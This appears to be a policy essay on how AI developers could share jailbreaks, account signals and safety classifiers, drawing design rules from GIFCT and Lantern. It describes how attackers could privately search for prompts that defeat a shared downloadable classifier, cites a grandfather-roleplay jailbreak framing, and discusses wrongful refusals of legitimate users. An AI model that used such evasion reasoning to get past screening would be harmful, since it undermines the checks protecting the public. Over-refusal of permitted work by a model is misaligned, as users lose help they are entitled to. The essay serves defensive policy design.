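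Sharing account indicators requires the most caution. Suppose companies share a list of 10,000 accounts and 5% of the entries are mistakes. If every recipient bans the people on the list, 500 innocent people lose access to all the main chatbots at once. Competition law is another difficulty, because rivals that jointly refuse to serve certain customers may be organising an illegal boycott. A company takes less legal risk if it investigates its own user and makes its own decision. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with competition law, but exchanging jailbreaks is easier to defend under that law than sharing a list of banned users would be.

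Sharing a classifier can protect privacy better than sharing examples. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review* (2025) mentions a classifier that detects grooming in Korean. A company that uses it can benefit from other people's labelled examples without receiving the messages.

Shared test sets would help small developers check their safeguards when they cannot get real extremist material. A set of 1,000 prompts, half from extremists and half from reporters, historians and novelists, would reveal both missed threats and needless refusals. Companies should keep part of the set secret from the teams that train their models. Otherwise a model may learn the test prompts, and its score will overstate its ability to handle new ones.

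### One classifier for everyone

If one safety model became the standard, every company that used it would have the same blind spots. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many companies rely on the same classifier.
2. A request that gets past the classifier at one company will usually get past it at the others.
3. Attackers can look for such requests, and can do so in private if the classifier is free to download.
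4. One discovery can therefore defeat the screening at many companies at once.

The argument is sound, but its importance depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose ten chatbots each have a classifier that misses 5% of forbidden requests. If all ten use the same classifier, a given request has a 5% chance of succeeding, and it then succeeds everywhere. If they use different classifiers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses the request is about 40%. Someone who needs a single answer about explosives can try all ten, so variety alone does not stop them. Variety may even help them, unless they have time to search for a wording that defeats the shared classifier.

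Using different classifiers helps much more when the same text has to pass through two systems. A supporter of an extremist group might ask a chatbot for 10,000 different propaganda posts and upload the results to a social network. If the chatbot and the network have independent classifiers that each miss 5%, about 25 posts get past both. If they use the same classifier with the same policy and threshold, about 500 do, because the second check misses the same posts as the first.

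Wrongful refusals also do more harm when companies share a classifier. A historian whom Claude refuses can try ChatGPT, but this would not help if both companies used the same screening model. Critics of GIFCT similarly object that users cannot escape a decision by changing platforms.

The main argument for sharing imperfect classifiers is that many small developers would otherwise have no adequate screening. A classifier that misses 20% of forbidden requests has serious blind spots, but a company without one relies entirely on its model to refuse them. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for developers that lack enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk. ROOST argues that many small platforms cannot afford commercial tools and lack the engineers to build their own.

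Companies using gpt-oss-safeguard do not have to adopt OpenAI's rules, according to ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. Different policies will lead to different decisions, but these companies all depend on the same model to interpret the text, so their policies will not help if it misreads a dialect or misses a coded phrase.

Companies that look for child abuse images already rely heavily on the same tools, though many use more than one. In 2025, 37 members of the Tech Coalition used PhotoDNA, 21 used Safer Hash from the non-profit Thorn, and 13 used PDQ. Seventeen also had their own hashing systems. An edit that defeats PhotoDNA could therefore affect 37 companies, but some of them could still catch the image with another tool.

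ROOST's collection gives small companies a similar choice of safety models. How much variety this adds is uncertain, because models from different companies may have learned from similar data. Researchers could test this by running 1,000 extremist messages through two of the models. If each model misses 100 messages and their errors are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same messages. If they miss 80 of the same messages, using both adds little protection over using one.

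A small developer should use the free classifier, write its own policy and add checks for the abuse it sees most. Large companies have the money to train their own classifiers and should keep doing so, even if the shared one becomes slightly more accurate on average.

### Design rules from GIFCT's record

GIFCT has shared hashes for almost a decade, long enough to show which early decisions are hard to correct. Its experience suggests five rules for sharing safety tools and signals among AI companies.

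#### Share the evidence and leave the verdict to the recipient

Members of GIFCT and participants in Lantern share labels and decide for themselves what to do about a match. Suppose a novelist spends a week asking a chatbot for speeches by a fictional terrorist, and the chatbot's company closes the account. If it shares only the label "terrorist user", other companies will probably ban the novelist too. If it reports that the user asked for 14 recruitment speeches and said they were for a novel, other companies can check what the user has done on their own services.

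The rule works only if recipients have time to investigate. BSR warned that legal pressure could push Lantern's participants to act on every signal, or even to do so automatically. A company can reasonably block a shared jailbreak prompt immediately, since a mistake would deny a user only one answer, but it should not close an account solely because another company flagged it.

#### Keep enough of the original to check the entry

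A hash can remain in GIFCT's database after the file needed to check whether it is correct is gone. AI companies could create the same problem. Suppose one company reports a user to another for planning an attack, then deletes the conversation three months later. If the user appeals to the second company ten months after the report, nobody can tell whether the request was a threat or a scene from a play.

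The company that reports an account should therefore keep the relevant messages, with other people's details removed, for as long as the entry is active. If privacy law requires the company to delete those messages, the entry should expire on the same day. This will remove some correct entries, which is acceptable for accounts because a person who still wants to cause harm will probably produce new evidence.

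#### Make removals spread as fast as additions

Meta left a harmless Colombian cartoon in one of its banks even after 210 users had won their appeals. Trained classifiers make mistakes even harder to correct. Suppose several attackers begin their prompts with "answer as my late grandfather would", and a company adds the phrase to a shared list of jailbreaks. Chatbots would then start refusing grieving people who want to imagine talking to a relative.

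Deleting the phrase from the list solves the problem at companies that compare prompts with the list directly. A company that trained a classifier on the phrase has to retrain it, preferably with harmless examples that use the same words. Each recipient should therefore record which shared entries it used in which classifier. The exchange should announce withdrawals as prominently as new warnings and ask recipients to confirm that they have acted on them. GIFCT's members rarely leave feedback on hashes, so an exchange should not rely on voluntary reports of mistakes.

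A finished classifier is even harder to recall. ROOST presents it as an advantage that gpt-oss-safeguard can "never be withdrawn or rolled back", since no company can take it away from people who depend on it. But OpenAI also cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. According to the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026*, OpenAI also offers ModAPI, a classifier that runs on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI can correct a hosted classifier for every user at once, but users must send OpenAI their content and accept its changes.

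#### Fix the scope in writing

GIFCT publishes its criteria for entries, so outsiders could see when it moved beyond groups on the UN list. The Forum's categories and permitted uses are a good start, but the April 2026 exchange about distillation raises questions about what they cover. The agreement covers "unauthorized access" to models, which may include using thousands of false accounts to copy a model. The Forum's public definition does not make clear whether it also includes a developer that pays for ordinary access and breaks the terms of service.

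A written scope should therefore include a few examples of what does not qualify. For distillation, the Forum could limit sharing to technical signs of large-scale copying and exclude prices, customer lists and plans for new products. It should also announce any new category before companies use it. This would also protect members, because a competition authority may be less lenient toward a safety exchange that gradually becomes a way to fight commercial rivals.

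#### Admit outside auditors early

GIFCT still publishes no error rate for matches, five years after BSR reported broad support for an outside review. For Lantern, BSR suggested exploring third-party audits and access for trusted researchers once companies were using the programme more. Waiting made some sense when only ten companies took part and there was little to audit. Companies have now shared more than 2 million signals through Lantern, and they may have deleted the evidence behind the early ones if an audit starts late.

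An auditor could check the Forum's exchange fairly simply, by picking 200 jailbreaks that members shared at least 60 days earlier and trying them on all six companies' models. If, for example, 50 still worked on at least one model, the Forum could publish that number without printing a prompt or naming a company. Unlike a count of shared jailbreaks, this would show whether sharing leads to repairs.

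Outside experts have less influence now. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes developers who listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines and do not guarantee a fix. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has an interest in a larger role for outside testers. But he has better access than most researchers, which makes his complaint more persuasive. The Forum itself argues in its May brief that today's norms will be difficult to revise once a major incident forces quick decisions, which is a good reason to bring in auditors now.

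### Where GIFCT is a poor model

A leaked jailbreak is more dangerous than a leaked list of hashes, because anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it, while the hashes are of little use to a terrorist. The rules about evidence and auditors therefore conflict with safety, since both increase the number of people who can see dangerous material. The answer a jailbreak produced may be more dangerous than the prompt, so for chemical weapons, a company could keep the prompt and a severity grade but delete the answer. An auditor could then rerun the prompt on the company's secure computers. The company would have to keep the old version of the model, because the prompt might fail on a newer one.

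The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each company independently has a 1% chance of leaking the collection in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six companies and 63% with 100. The Forum plans to let other frontier developers into the exchange and to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish. It would be reckless to send every small developer the raw jailbreaks for biological weapons. Those developers could instead receive a trained classifier or a general description of the tactic, though they would then have to trust examples they cannot inspect.

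Extremist propaganda is less dangerous to share than weapons instructions. A recruitment speech can still persuade people, but supporters have usually already published many like it. An exchange about extremism could therefore admit more companies and auditors than the Forum can for biology, if the law lets them possess the material.

Unlike the effect of a video, the effect of a jailbreak also depends on the system that receives it. An execution video is the same on YouTube and Dropbox, but a prompt may work on one version of Claude and fail on Gemini. A shared entry should therefore record which model the prompt worked on and when, and companies should retest it after major updates. Otherwise, the list will fill up with prompts that no longer work, and classifiers trained on them may block harmless requests for no benefit.

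Companies also have less incentive to contribute. A platform that hashes an ISIS video reveals almost nothing about its own product, but a developer that reports a jailbreak usually admits to a flaw in its model. The developer may be tempted to share minor flaws and withhold embarrassing ones. The Forum's limits on how recipients can use the information should reduce this temptation. An auditor could check for withholding by comparing what a company shared with its internal record of serious jailbreaks.

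AI companies usually have more time than GIFCT's members to check a signal. Attack footage can spread to many platforms within minutes, so GIFCT's members cannot wait long for a second opinion. If an AI company finds a jailbreak that is not yet public, it can usually wait a day for another company to reproduce the result before everyone acts on it.
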